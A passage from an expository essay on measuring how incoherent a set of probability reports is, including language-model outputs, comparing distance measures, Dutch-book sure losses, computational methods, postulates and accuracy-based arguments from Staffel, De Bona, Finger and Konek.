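The choice of distance matters more when a report is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model outputs 0.99 for a statement and 0.40 for its negation. The second report implies 0.60 for the statement, so the projection replaces 0.99 and 0.60 with a single number x and assigns 1 − x to the negation.

Under L1, every x from 0.60 to 0.99 is equally close, at a distance of 0.39. L2 and L∞ both give the midpoint, 0.795. The L∞ answer is unique this time because both reports have to move by the same amount. Dividing each report by their sum is a simpler repair and gives 0.71, which is also one of the L1 solutions.

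Minimizing KL gives x ≈ 0.924. As x changes, the KL term for each estimate changes at a rate equal to the log odds of x minus the log odds of the estimate. These rates sum to zero at the minimum, so the log odds of x are the average of the log odds of 0.99 and 0.60. Since those odds are 99 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, the odds of x are √(99 × 1.5), about 12.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.924. Equivalently, we can take the geometric mean of 0.99 and 0.60 for the statement (0.771) and of 0.01 and 0.40 for the negation (0.063), then divide both by their sum.

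The L2 projection gives the statement about a one in five chance of being false, and the KL projection gives it about one in thirteen. The KL result depends heavily on the last digits of an extreme report. If the model had output 0.9999 instead of 0.99, L2 would give 0.800 and KL would give 0.992.

Swapping x and the report in the KL formula gives 0.795 again. Hess and Levine show that this reversed divergence gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when each report is a frequency from a separate sample. Suppose one investigator found the statement true in 99 of 100 trials, and another found the negation true in 40 of 100, and so the statement true in 60. Together they found the statement true in 159 of 200 trials, or 79.5 percent. Hess and Levine recommend the reversed form for combining independent sources. For a forecaster who expects a logarithmic score, they recommend the original form,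 which in that case comes with a guarantee about accuracy. Two answers from the same language model are hardly independent samples, so the argument from pooled data does not obviously apply to them.

In another of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and the reported probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The table adds the L2 projection to their results.

| Report | L2 | KL | KL reversed |
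|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.695 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The reports add up to 1.69. L2 would remove the same amount from each, but the first report reaches zero before the total falls to 1. L2 therefore assigns zero probability to an outcome that the reporter considered 10 percent likely. KL never lowers a report between 0 and 1 to zero if the event is possible, because the penalty rises too steeply near zero.

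### Computing the projection

Under L∞, we look for weights on the atoms that give the smallest ε such that each event's coherent probability is within ε of its reported probability. Under L1, each event has its own ε and we minimise their sum. Both are linear programs. L2 gives a quadratic program, with the same constraints on the weights but a sum of squares to minimise. For KL, Hess and Levine start with equal weights on all atoms and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that reduces the divergence fastest.

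The L1 and L∞ programs are the duals of the bettor's programs under the matching caps. A standard solver finds the solutions to a program and its dual together, so one calculation gives both the nearest coherent probabilities and the best Dutch book.

The difficulty is again the number of atoms, which is more than a billion for thirty logically unrelated events. Some event sets avoid the problem because the investigator builds them from a few atoms. Andrews and Sarkar divide each day's stock return into four ranges. One day then has four atoms, from which they form 14 events, and four days have 256 atoms. But no known method is fast for every event set. Computer scientists call the question of whether any distribution reproduces a set of reports probabilistic satisfiability. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for many other problems that have no known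 polynomial-time algorithm. If every report is 1, for example, the reports are coherent only if some atom makes all the statements true, and finding such an atom is the standard satisfiability problem of logic. Computing the distance is at least as hard, because the distance is zero exactly when the reports are coherent.

A solution needs few atoms. De Bona and Finger note that if any distribution reproduces n reports, some distribution does so with positive weight on at most n + 1 atoms. For thirty events, that is at most 31 atoms out of a billion. Column generation, named after the columns of M, adds atoms only as needed. It solves the problem for a few atoms, finds the best bets against the reports in those atoms, and looks for another atom in which these bets would do worse. If it finds one, it adds that atom to the list and repeats the calculation.

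In the weather example under L∞, we could begin with only the atoms "rain and wind" and "neither". With these atoms, all three events have the same probability, and the best value is 0.55, at a distance of 0.35. The matching bets are to sell 0.5 on rain and buy 0.5 on wind, which wins 0.35 in both atoms but loses 0.15 if there is rain without wind. We add that atom and solve again. The distance falls to 0.1, and the new bets (buy 0.5 on wind, sell 0.5 on both) win 0.1 in all three atoms. They win 0.6 in the one remaining atom, "wind only". Since they win at least 0.1 in every atom, the calculation stops without adding "wind only". With many events, finding the atom in which the bets do worst can itself be hard, but it does not require storing a billion columns.

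Another way to save time is local repair, which corrects a few related reports at a time. It can create new conflicts, however, and even when it removes them all it may move the reports further than necessary. An event set from De Bona and Finger shows both problems. Suppose the reports are 0.6 for "rain and wind", 0.5 for "rain without wind" and 0.8 for rain. The first two events exclude each other but their probabilities add up to 1.1, while every other pair is coherent. Under L2, the nearest repair of the first pair is 0.55 and 0.45. These add up to 1, which implies that rain is certain and conflicts with the report of 0.8. Repairing all three reports next gives about 0.48, 0.38 and 0.87, which is coherent, but the coherent set nearest to the original reports is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Measuring incoherence with only selected consistency checks has a similar limit. Andrews and Sarkar contrast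 the checks of Paleka and colleagues with their own measure, which covers every rule for a given event set.

### Reports of conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities make the problem harder because coherence then requires some unknowns to be products of others. Suppose someone gives probabilities for wind, for rain given wind, and for both. They are coherent only if the third is the product of the first two. The lists 0.2, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.8, 0.8, 0.64 both meet this condition, but their midpoint, 0.5, 0.5, 0.34, does not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The coherent set is therefore not convex, and the argument for a unique nearest point no longer works. A computer search can also get stuck at a solution that is better than those around it but not the best overall.

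De Bona and Finger adopt Potyka's solution, which is to measure a different error. If the report for rain given wind is q, the error is P(rain and wind) − q × P(wind). This is zero when the conditional report is right, and because q is fixed, it is linear in the weights on the atoms. Minimising the total or the largest error is therefore again a linear program. The minimum still equals a sure loss, provided the bettor can make conditional bets, which return the price if the condition fails.

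De Bona and Staffel give an example in which someone reports probabilities of 0.4 for "rain and wind", 0.4 for "wind without rain", 0.8 for wind and 0.2 for no wind. These are coherent and imply 0.5 for rain given wind, but the person reports 0.4. The error is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. A bettor can win that amount in pounds by selling the person a £1 bet on "rain and wind" for 40 pence and a 40 pence bet on no wind for 8 pence, and buying a conditional £1 bet on rain given wind for 40 pence. If there is no wind, the conditional bet is called off and she gets her 40 pence back, pays out 40 pence on the no-wind bet, and keeps 8 pence. If there is wind, the two £1 bets cancel each other out whether or not it rains, and she keeps 8 pence.

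The conditional report was wrong by 0.1, but the error is only 0.08 because the method multiplies by the probability of wind. If that probability were 0.01, a conditional report that was wrong by 0.5 would contribute an error of only 0.005. This makes sense for betting, since a bet conditional on wind would nearly always be called off, but it can hide a serious inconsistency in what a model outputs about rare conditions. Someone who reports only 0.9 for rain given wind and 0.9 for no rain given wind has an error of zero, because a distribution in which wind has probability zero satisfies any report conditional on wind. If the same person also reports 0.5 for wind, the smallest total error rises to 0.4.

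## Which measure of incoherence is the right one?

An investigator has to choose a cap on the stakes, but she doesn't have to choose between bets and distances, because under either cap the sure loss equals a distance to the nearest coherent set of credences. Suppose Ann and Ben each give probabilities for two unrelated statements and their negations. Ann's probabilities for the first statement and its negation add up to 1.3, and her second pair adds up to 1. Each of Ben's pairs adds up to 1.2. With total stakes capped at 1, the sure loss is 0.15 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben. With each stake capped at 1, it is 0.3 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. So Ann is more incoherent than Ben under the first cap and less incoherent under the second. Schervish and colleagues derived both ways of sizing a package of bets from the same list of conditions, so those conditions don't determine which cap to use.

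In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) asks which measure captures how incoherent a person's credences are as a whole. Many philosophers hold that rational credences obey the probability axioms, and a common objection is that no human can do this. A measure of overall incoherence would at least let us explain what it means for people to come closer to the ideal. Staffel considers three kinds of measure: a comparison of coherent subsets, the sure loss under various caps, and the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

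### Zynda's coherent subsets

In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed comparing people by how much of what they believe is coherent. An incoherent set of credences can have many coherent subsets, and on his account a person is closer to the ideal when the coherent part is larger. He likened coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but we can still use the specification to judge some parts better than others.

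This comparison ignores the size of a fault. Reports of 0.5 and 0.51 for a statement and its negation have the same coherent subsets as reports of 0.9 and 0.9, namely each report by itself. Now suppose one person gives probabilities for ten unrelated statements and their negations, and every pair adds up to 1.01. Another person has nine pairs that add up to exactly 1 and a tenth that adds up to 1.8. Every subset that is coherent for the first person is also coherent for the second, and the second person's nine exact pairs are coherent too. By Zynda's standard the second person is therefore more coherent, even though her L1 distance from coherence is 0.8 and the first person's is only 0.1.

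Zynda acknowledged that someone whose credences are everywhere close to a probability function could come out very badly on his account, because so little of what she believes is exactly coherent. He regarded numerical closeness as a separate kind of comparison and thought both were worth developing. Staffel answers that numerical closeness is what we naturally care about when we ask how far someone is from being coherent. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of her later book *Unsettled Thoughts*, finds her case for quantitative measures convincing. Her case is hard to dispute if the question is how incoherent someone is overall, but an investigator can still use coherent subsets to identify which reports she could use together unchanged.

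### Why the cap on stakes matters

Suppose someone reports credences of 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and, on an unrelated subject, 0.8 for a home win and 0.5 for any other result. Each pair adds up to 1.3. A bettor sells her both tickets in a pair at prices that match her credences, and each ticket pays £1 if it wins. The bettor collects £1.30 and pays out £1. With stakes capped at £1 per ticket, the bettor can make 30 pence on one pair and 60 pence on both.

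If her stakes can add up to no more than 1, she can put 0.5 on each ticket in the first pair and make 15 pence. If she puts 0.25 on each of the four tickets instead, she still makes 15 pence. The second pair therefore adds nothing to the score, even though it is just as incoherent as the first.

Staffel explains why in her appendix, using a proof she credits to Kenny Easwaran. If one Dutch book yields a on total stakes of b, and another yields c on total stakes of d, their rates are a/b and c/d. Together they yield a + c on total stakes of b + d, and the combined rate, (a + c)/(b + d), lies between the two original rates, or equals them if they are the same. The bettor therefore can't improve on her best Dutch book by adding a separate one, and she lowers her rate if the added one is worse. Staffel calls this the swamping problem because the worst incoherence hides the rest.

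In one of Staffel's examples, a person has credences of 0.6 in a statement, 0.5 in its negation, and 0.9 in a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't". The bettor can buy the ticket on the tautology for 90 pence and collect £1, a rate of 0.1. The other two credences would give a rate of only 0.05, so the bettor ignores them. The person's score would stay at 0.1 if she made the pair coherent, or if she made it worse by raising the 0.5 to 0.6. Staffel concludes that this measure is no good for judging whether someone's reasoning has improved. With each stake capped at 1, the score is 0.2 for the original credences, 0.1 if the pair is made coherent, and 0.3 if it is made worse.

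The Dutch book measure Staffel defends therefore divides the bettor's guaranteed win by the largest single stake, which is equivalent to capping each stake at 1. Schervish and colleagues call this the neutral/max normalisation. Unlike her earlier proposal, it allows fractional stakes. The measure corresponds to the L1 distance, by the duality proof in the previous section. According to De Bona and Staffel, she argues for this pairing in *Unsettled Thoughts*.

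Her examples are strong evidence against the measure that caps total stakes, and against L∞, which always gives the same number as that measure. They are less decisive between L1 and L2. Under L2, the person with two pairs that each add up to 1.3 is about 0.21 from coherence on one pair and 0.30 on both, so the second fault does count. Unlike L1, L2 gives extra weight to large faults. For example, one pair that is off by 0.3 and three unrelated pairs that are each off by 0.1 have the same L1 distance, 0.3, but their L2 distances are about 0.21 and 0.12. The axioms of probability don't determine whether one large fault is worse than three small ones.

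Capping total stakes, which gives the L∞ distance, also ranks faults oddly. Suppose that any 99 of 100 statements could be true together, but not all 100, and someone reports a probability of 1 for each. Lowering every report to 0.99 restores coherence, so the L∞ distance is 0.01, while the L1 distance is 1. A statement and its negation with probabilities that add up to 1.03 have a higher L∞ distance, 0.015. De Bona and Finger point out that when every report is 1, L∞ agrees with a measure Knight devised for ordinary logic, which is based on the highest probability that all the sentences could reach at once, here 0.99. L∞ is low in this example because the correction is divided among 100 statements. Anyone who thinks a contradiction is equally bad however many statements it takes to produce it will prefer L1.

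### Three postulates that conflict

Rather than judging measures by examples, we could write down the conditions that a good measure has to meet and see which measures meet them. Researchers in probabilistic logic call these conditions postulates. Thimm adapted a number of them from Hunter and Konieczny's work on inconsistency in ordinary logic, and De Bona and Finger found a problem with three of them:

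- Consistency. The measure is zero if the reports are coherent, and positive otherwise.
- Independence. Deleting a report that belongs to no minimal conflict doesn't change the measure. A minimal conflict is an incoherent set of reports that becomes coherent if we delete any one of them.
- Continuity. A small enough change in the reports makes only a small change in the measure.

De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can satisfy all three, though each sounds reasonable. Their example uses the same three events as the local repair in the previous section, with reports of slightly above 0.5 for "rain and wind", 0.5 for "rain without wind", and 0.8 for rain. The first two reports form the only minimal conflict, since each is coherent on its own with the report for rain. So by independence, the measure must be the same with or without the report for rain.

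As the first report falls towards 0.5, the first two reports become coherent in the limit, so by consistency and continuity their measure must shrink to zero. By independence, the measure for all three reports must also shrink to zero. But reports of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 are incoherent, because the first two imply that rain is certain. Consistency therefore requires a positive measure at that point, which contradicts the zero required by continuity.

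The L1 distance shows which postulate fails in practice.

| Report for "rain and wind" | L1 distance, first two reports | L1 distance, all three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both columns change smoothly and are zero only for coherent reports, but they never agree, so L1 violates independence.

De Bona and Finger think we should give up independence. Consistency is the minimum requirement for a measure, and continuity reflects that probabilities are quantities. Independence comes from ordinary logic, where the only way to repair an inconsistent set of sentences is to throw some of them out. If we throw out either of the first two weather reports, the report for rain is harmless. But we can also repair probabilities by adjusting them, and the adjusted pair can still conflict with the report for rain, as in the earlier local repair.

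Their replacement relies on a more general kind of repair, which widens reports into intervals instead of deleting them. The repair is complete when the whole set is coherent and no interval could be narrower unless another were wider. For reports of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, one such repair is 0.55 to 0.6 for "rain and wind", 0.45 to 0.5 for "rain without wind", and 0.8 to 1 for rain. De Bona and Finger call a report innocuous if every such repair leaves it unchanged. The report for rain is not innocuous, since this repair widens it. If the person had also said that the probability of wind was between 0.3 and 0.8, that report would be innocuous, because it is compatible with every such repair of the other three.

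The weakened postulate, i-independence, requires only that deleting an innocuous report leaves the measure unchanged. Thimm had already suggested an even weaker postulate, which applies only to reports that share no basic statements with the rest. De Bona and Finger object that such reports are probably rare, because the statements in a real set tend to be logically connected.

L1, L2 and L∞ all satisfy consistency, continuity, i-independence and monotonicity (adding a report never lowers the measure). These postulates don't single out one measure, and De Bona and Finger acknowledge that a great many measures satisfy them. The measures that scale a bet by what one side could lose can violate continuity. For example, the reporter's rate of loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as she gives an impossible event any positive probability. De Bona and Finger show that such jumps can't happen while every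 report is strictly between 0 and 1.

Two further properties separate L1 from L∞. A measure is super-additive if, when we combine two sets of reports with none in common, the whole scores at least the sum of the parts. It is normalised if it never exceeds 1. Among this family of distances, only L1 is super-additive and only L∞ is normalised. No sensible measure could be both. If one incoherent pair scores 0.3, then under super-additivity four unrelated pairs just like it must score at least 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. The postulates make the disagreement over the two caps precise, but they don't resolve it.

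### How the score depends on the questions

The score also depends on which events the investigator asks about. The table gives scores for two reports that add up to 1.3, both on their own and as part of larger sets of events.

| Reports | Total stakes at most 1 | Each stake at most 1 | Each stake at most 1, divided by number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incoherent pair | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
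| Two unrelated incoherent pairs | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| One incoherent pair, both questions asked twice | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| One incoherent pair and one coherent pair | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

In the third row the person gives the same answers both times. She is no more incoherent than before, but her L1 score doubles, as if she had made a mistake about something new. Hess and Levine allow an event set to list an event more than once, so the calculation doesn't remove the repeats automatically.

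Repeating only one of the questions can change which coherent credences are nearest. If the person reports 0.7 for rain twice and 0.6 for no rain once, the L1 distance stays at 0.3. Before the repeat, any probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.7 was equally near. Afterwards only 0.7 is nearest, because changing the repeated report adds twice as much to the distance. The L2 projection also moves, from 0.55 to 0.6. An investigator who asks about rain in several ways therefore gives that question extra weight, even if she doesn't mean to.

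De Bona and Finger's framework offers a remedy, since it lets the investigator choose how much weight to give a change in each report. They intended the weights to reflect the reporter's confidence, but an investigator could also use them to give two copies of a question half the usual weight each. There is no obvious rule for how much weight questions should share when they only partly overlap. For example, "rain", "rain and wind" and "rain without wind" are three different events, but any two of their probabilities determine the third.

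Investigators must also decide whether to treat differently worded sentences about the same event separately. De Bona and Staffel attach credences to sentences, so a person can have different credences in two logically equivalent claims. Someone who gives 0.7 for "it will rain" and 0.6 for "it won't stay dry" is incoherent by 0.1 under L1. An investigator who treated both sentences as one event and averaged the answers would find no incoherence.

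Dividing by the number of reports corrects for the length of the questionnaire, but it also lets extra coherent answers lower the average. In the last row of the table, two such answers halve it without making the original answers any more coherent. An investigator could bring the average as close to zero as she liked by asking one question about each of many unrelated events, since those answers cannot conflict.

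We also can't correct for unanswered questions by assuming that extra answers would balance out. De Bona and Staffel note that adding a credence can never reduce the L1 distance, since the old reports need at least as much adjustment as before. They also note that someone can always fill a gap without increasing the distance, by picking a probability that agrees with one of the nearest coherent sets. A model that leaves a question unanswered therefore gets the same score as one that answers it as coherently as possible. In the weather example, where the L1 distance is 0.2, every nearest set gives "wind" the same probability as "wind and rain", so "wind without rain" must have probability 0. If the model reports 0 for "wind without rain", the distance stays at 0.2, and if it reports 0.1, the distance rises to 0.3.

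We therefore can't compare the totals of two people who answered different questions. We can't safely compare their worst faults either, because a longer questionnaire has more room for a bad fault. Someone who answered only unrelated questions will score zero whatever she says. The comparison is fair if we restrict it to the questions both people answered, but this can exclude the reports that conflict.

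### Different measures for different purposes

An auditor who wants to know whether a set of probabilities contains any serious fault has good reason to cap the total stakes. The resulting measure, the L∞ distance, doesn't grow merely because she asks more questions, and coherent answers don't dilute it. She can also use it to check whether rounding could explain the incoherence. Rounding coherent probabilities to two decimal places moves each report by at most 0.005, so rounding alone can't explain an L∞ distance above 0.005, however many reports there are. The L1 distance that rounding could cause rises with the number of reports and could reach 1 for two hundred. Andrews and Sarkar use the cap on total stakes for language models.

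L1 seems better for ranking people or models, or for checking whether one of them has improved, provided that they all answer the same questions. It falls whenever someone repairs a fault, whereas L∞ might not change until they repair the worst one. L2 is a reasonable alternative for anyone who thinks large faults deserve extra weight. If many of the questions overlap, it would be sensible to check whether removing some of them changes the ranking.

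A single score doesn't show which reports are at fault, but the calculation behind it can help. The linear program that finds the best Dutch book also gives the stake on each report, and the bettor is exploiting the reports with non-zero stakes. In the weather example, these are the reports for wind and for both. Minimal conflicts can also help, but they can leave out a report that matters, such as the 0.8 for rain in De Bona and Finger's example. De Bona and Finger propose looking instead for "inescapable conflicts", which are incoherent sets that may stay incoherent even after we repair smaller sets within them. The three reports in their example together form one.

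Konek argues in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that the sure loss is a poor measure of how useful a person's credences are for making decisions. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and he has a credence of 0.2 in heads but also 0.2 in tails. With total stakes capped, his sure loss is 0.3. He must choose between an option that pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and another that loses 1 for heads and pays 6 for tails. Given the real chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he correctly chooses the second.

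If he then changes both credences to 0.5, his sure loss falls to zero, but the first option now seems to be worth 3.5 and the second only 2.5, so he makes the worse choice. He would have made the same choice before if he had relied on his credence in tails. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 also have a sure loss of zero, and they lead him to the better option whichever credence he relies on. Konek accepts that a positive sure loss indicates some defect in how credences guide action, but its size doesn't measure how well they guide it.

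Measures of incoherence can also be tested against measures of inaccuracy. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) examines the claims that more accurate credences are better and that less incoherent credences are better. It finds that the two claims are compatible, though not equivalent, for suitable pairs of measures. If a measure of incoherence is incompatible with a measure of inaccuracy, that can be a reason to reject one of them.

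## Does moving to the nearest coherent probabilities make them better?

Once we know the outcome, we can check whether a forecaster's original reports or their nearest coherent replacements were closer to the truth. A scoring rule gives each report a penalty based on its value and whether the event happened. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise her expected penalty only by reporting her true credence. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the report and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

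### A better total in every outcome

The weather reports were 0.9 for rain, 0.2 for wind and 0.4 for both, and the nearest coherent set under L2 is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. For each atom, the table gives the sum of the Brier scores for the three events.

| Atom | Original reports | Nearest coherent set | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Rain only | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
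| Wind only | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The coherent set has the lower total in every row, so the forecaster could have known in advance that it would score better. Philosophers say one set of credences accuracy-dominates another when it is less inaccurate in every atom. According to Konek, de Finetti showed that credences avoid a sure loss exactly when no other credences dominate them under the Brier score. De Finetti thought of the penalties as practical losses. Beginning in 1998, the philosopher James Joyce instead treated inaccuracy as a fault in how credences represent the world, which gives an argument for coherence that does not involve betting.

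Predd and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2009, which Hess and Levine use to motivate the choice of a divergence. Each strictly proper score that varies continuously with the report has a matching divergence, which is the extra penalty someone should expect for reporting q when the probability of an event is p. For the Brier score this is (p − q)², so the matching projection is the L2 one. For the logarithmic score it is the KL divergence. By the theorem, moving to the matching projection lowers the total score in every atom by at least the divergence between the projection and the reports. In the weather example, two reports each move by 0.1, so the Brier total must fall by at least 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, the KL projection lowers the total by about 0.05 in three atoms and 0.54 in "wind only".

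For the Brier score, we can prove the theorem with geometry. The total score in an atom is the squared distance from the reports to the corner of the cube for that atom. The line from the projection to the reports and the line from the projection to the corner meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving slightly from the projection towards the corner would give a coherent point closer to the reports, but the projection is already the closest coherent point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the reports to the corner is therefore at least the squared distance from the projection to the corner plus 0.02, the squared distance from the reports to the projection. Three of the corners lie on the face where wind and both have equal probability, so for them the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement is exactly 0.02. The corner for "wind only" is not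 on that face, so its angle is wider and the improvement is larger.

No other credences could guarantee an improvement of more than 0.02. Some distribution over the atoms produces the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and under that distribution these probabilities improve on the reports by 0.02 on average. Because the score is strictly proper, any other credences have a smaller average improvement, so they must improve by less than 0.02 in at least one atom. Strict propriety also explains why no credences can dominate a coherent set. A coherent set has the best average score under its own probabilities, and any credences that beat it in every atom would have a better average.

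Projection is guaranteed to improve the score only when the divergence matches the score. In the earlier example, a model gave 0.99 for a statement and 0.40 for its negation. The L2 projection gave the statement 0.795, and the KL projection gave it 0.924. If the statement turns out to be false, the original reports have a total Brier score of 1.34. The L2 projection lowers this to 1.26, but the KL projection raises it to 1.71. De Bona and Staffel note that no strictly proper score of this additive kind has L1 as its divergence. In the weather example, L1 treats lowering "both" to 0.2 as no worse than moving the two reports to 0.3, but if it is rainy and windy, lowering "both" to 0.2 raises the Brier total from 1.01 to 1.29.

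### No guarantee for a single forecast

The guarantee applies to the total Brier score over all the events. If there is no wind, correcting the forecast for wind from 0.2 to 0.3 raises its score from 0.04 to 0.09. The total still falls, because the score for "both" improves from 0.16 to 0.09. If there is rain and wind, the forecast for wind improves and the forecast for "both" gets worse. The two forecasts both improve only if there is wind without rain.

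A sailor who cares only about the wind therefore has no guarantee that the correction will help her. She would need a reason to think that the mistake was the 0.2 for wind rather than the 0.4 for both. The same applies to someone who needs the probability of only one event from a language model that outputs probabilities for fifty.

The guaranteed improvement is also small compared with how much the score varies with the weather. The original reports score 0.21 if there is rain without wind and 1.61 if there is wind without rain. A repair based on coherence alone cannot correct the 0.9 for rain, which accounts for about half of the larger score.

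### Moving part of the way

Most people can't make all their credences coherent, so it matters whether moving only partway towards coherence helps. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* proves that it does if they move straight towards the matching projection and the score is convex, meaning that the penalty for an average of two reports is never higher than the average of their penalties. The projection scores better than the original reports in every atom, so by convexity every point on the line between them does too.

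Moving the weather reports halfway to the nearest coherent probabilities gives 0.9, 0.25 and 0.35. The Brier total falls by 0.115 in the atom "wind only" and by 0.015 in the other three atoms. Half the correction therefore gives three quarters of the guaranteed improvement, because halving the distance quarters its square. The sure loss with each stake capped at 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

According to Konek's summary, Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* uses these two benefits to explain why it is good to be less incoherent. Accurate credences represent the world better, and credences that are harder to exploit are supposed to guide action better. If both benefits required perfect coherence, someone who could never reach it would have no reason to try.

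However, reducing the sure loss is easier than improving accuracy, so a smaller sure loss doesn't show that a forecaster has become more accurate. Moving halfway towards any coherent set of probabilities, even a badly chosen one, at least halves the sure loss. For example, if the forecaster leaves wind at 0.2 and lowers "both" from 0.4 to 0.3, the sure loss again falls to 0.1. But if it is rainy and windy, her Brier total rises from 1.01 to 1.14.

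### Do coherent credences lead to better decisions?

Konek, who doubts that the sure loss measures how well credences guide decisions, also uses the case of Joshua and his coin to compare two ways of becoming more coherent. Joshua's credences in heads and tails are both 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are both 0.5, and the chances he knows are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. The table shows what happens if he moves halfway to either pair, with the sure loss calculated for total stakes of at most 1.

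| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss | Brier total if heads | Brier total if tails | Average, using the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (original) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (towards 0.5 and 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 (towards the chances) | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Both moves reduce the sure loss by the same amount. Only the first is certain to improve his accuracy, but the second scores better on average, and Joshua knows the chances. Joyce replied that domination shows that Joshua's credences are faulty but doesn't imply that he should adopt the credences that dominate them. He should go back to his evidence, which supports 0.2 and 0.8. The nearest coherent set seems a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know where her mistake is, but Joshua can easily find his.

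Konek would keep Staffel's strategy but replace the sure loss with a measure of how well credences guide choices. Suppose a person must choose between two options whose payoffs depend on whether some event happens, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff given their credence in the event. The credence's loss is how much worse that option turns out than the other, or zero if it turns out at least as good. The credence's penalty is its average loss over all the choices the person might face. Konek proves that this penalty is a strictly proper score, under fairly weak assumptions about the weight given to each kind of choice.

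For example, suppose someone will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £1. She buys if the price is below her credence x. If it rains, she misses a profit of £1 minus the price whenever the price is above x. Averaged over all prices, this is (1 − x)²/2. If it stays dry, she loses the price whenever it is below x, which averages x²/2. Both figures are half the Brier score. Giving more weight to prices near £0 and £1 can produce the logarithmic score instead.

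Predd and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to decisions too. If the weather forecaster faces one such ticket for each of her three events, moving to the nearest coherent set reduces her average loss by at least a penny in total, whatever the weather. This is a much better measure of practical value than the sure loss, because it counts the results of ordinary choices and doesn't require an opponent to exploit her. But it has the same limit as the accuracy guarantee. If she is only ever offered tickets on wind, she may do worse with 0.3 than with 0.2.

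If accuracy and decisions are scored by different rules, a move that is certain to improve one score may not be certain to improve the other. Suppose someone has credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation, and we use the logarithmic score for decisions and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, for accuracy. Konek shows that no small move straight towards a coherent pair is guaranteed to improve both scores. He therefore assumes that the two scores are similar enough, and gives an exact condition for this. The Brier score is similar enough to either of the others. He acknowledges that he has no proper defence of assuming similarity, since the choices a person is likely to face have no obvious connection with the right measure of accuracy. He also proves the result only for a statement and its negation, and his measure covers only choices between two options.

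### What happens when an incoherent person learns something?

When a coherent person learns that it is windy, she should conditionalize, which means her new credence in rain should equal her earlier credence in rain given wind. If a person's credences are incoherent, dividing P(rain and wind) by P(wind) can be a poor guide to what her new credence should be. Suppose she has credences of 0.4 in "rain and wind", 0.4 in "wind without rain", 0.9 in wind and 0.2 in no wind. Dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives 4/9 for rain given wind and also 4/9 for no rain given wind, so the two add up to 8/9 instead of 1. Under L1, the nearest coherent set lowers wind to 0.8 and changes nothing else, so rain given wind becomes 1/2.

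De Bona and Staffel propose judging a person's plans for updating her credences by whether they add to her sure loss. If she plans to adopt a certain credence in rain on learning that it is windy, their rule, tolerant conditionalization, treats the plan as a conditional credence she already holds. The plan satisfies the rule if her sure loss, with each stake capped at 1, is the same with and without it. This happens exactly when the plan matches how a coherent person would update from one of the nearest coherent sets of credences.

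Their main example uses the same credences, except for a credence of 0.1 in no wind, and compares Jane and Clara, who both start with a sure loss of 0.1. Jane plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 in rain if she learns that it is windy, and her sure loss stays at 0.1. Clara plans to adopt 0.3, which raises her sure loss to 0.23. Both would be coherent after learning about the wind, but Clara's plan has little connection with what she believed before. Any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9, the range found earlier for these credences, would satisfy the rule.

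If Clara's conditional credence in rain given wind had been 0.3, her plan to adopt 0.3 would have been ordinary conditionalization. The plan would still have broken the new rule, because her sure loss would have risen from 0.23 to 0.36. People's plans and conditional credences don't always agree. De Bona and Staffel cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which people's credence in one event when they supposed that another had happened differed from their credence after they learned that it had.

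Under the rule, someone who learns nothing new should also move to one of the nearest coherent sets under L1. That set need not score better than her original credences in every atom, but if her credences concern outcomes of which exactly one will happen, she can choose plans that satisfy both the L1 rule and the corresponding rule for any additive, strictly proper score. For Jane's three outcomes ("rain and wind", "wind without rain" and "no wind"), the L2 projection is about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133, which is also one of the nearest sets under L1 and again gives 0.5 for rain given wind. De Bona and Staffel don't regard the rule as a requirement of rationality. Someone who discovers which of her credences was mistaken should correct that one, even if this breaks the rule.

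### Can luck decide who is more coherent?

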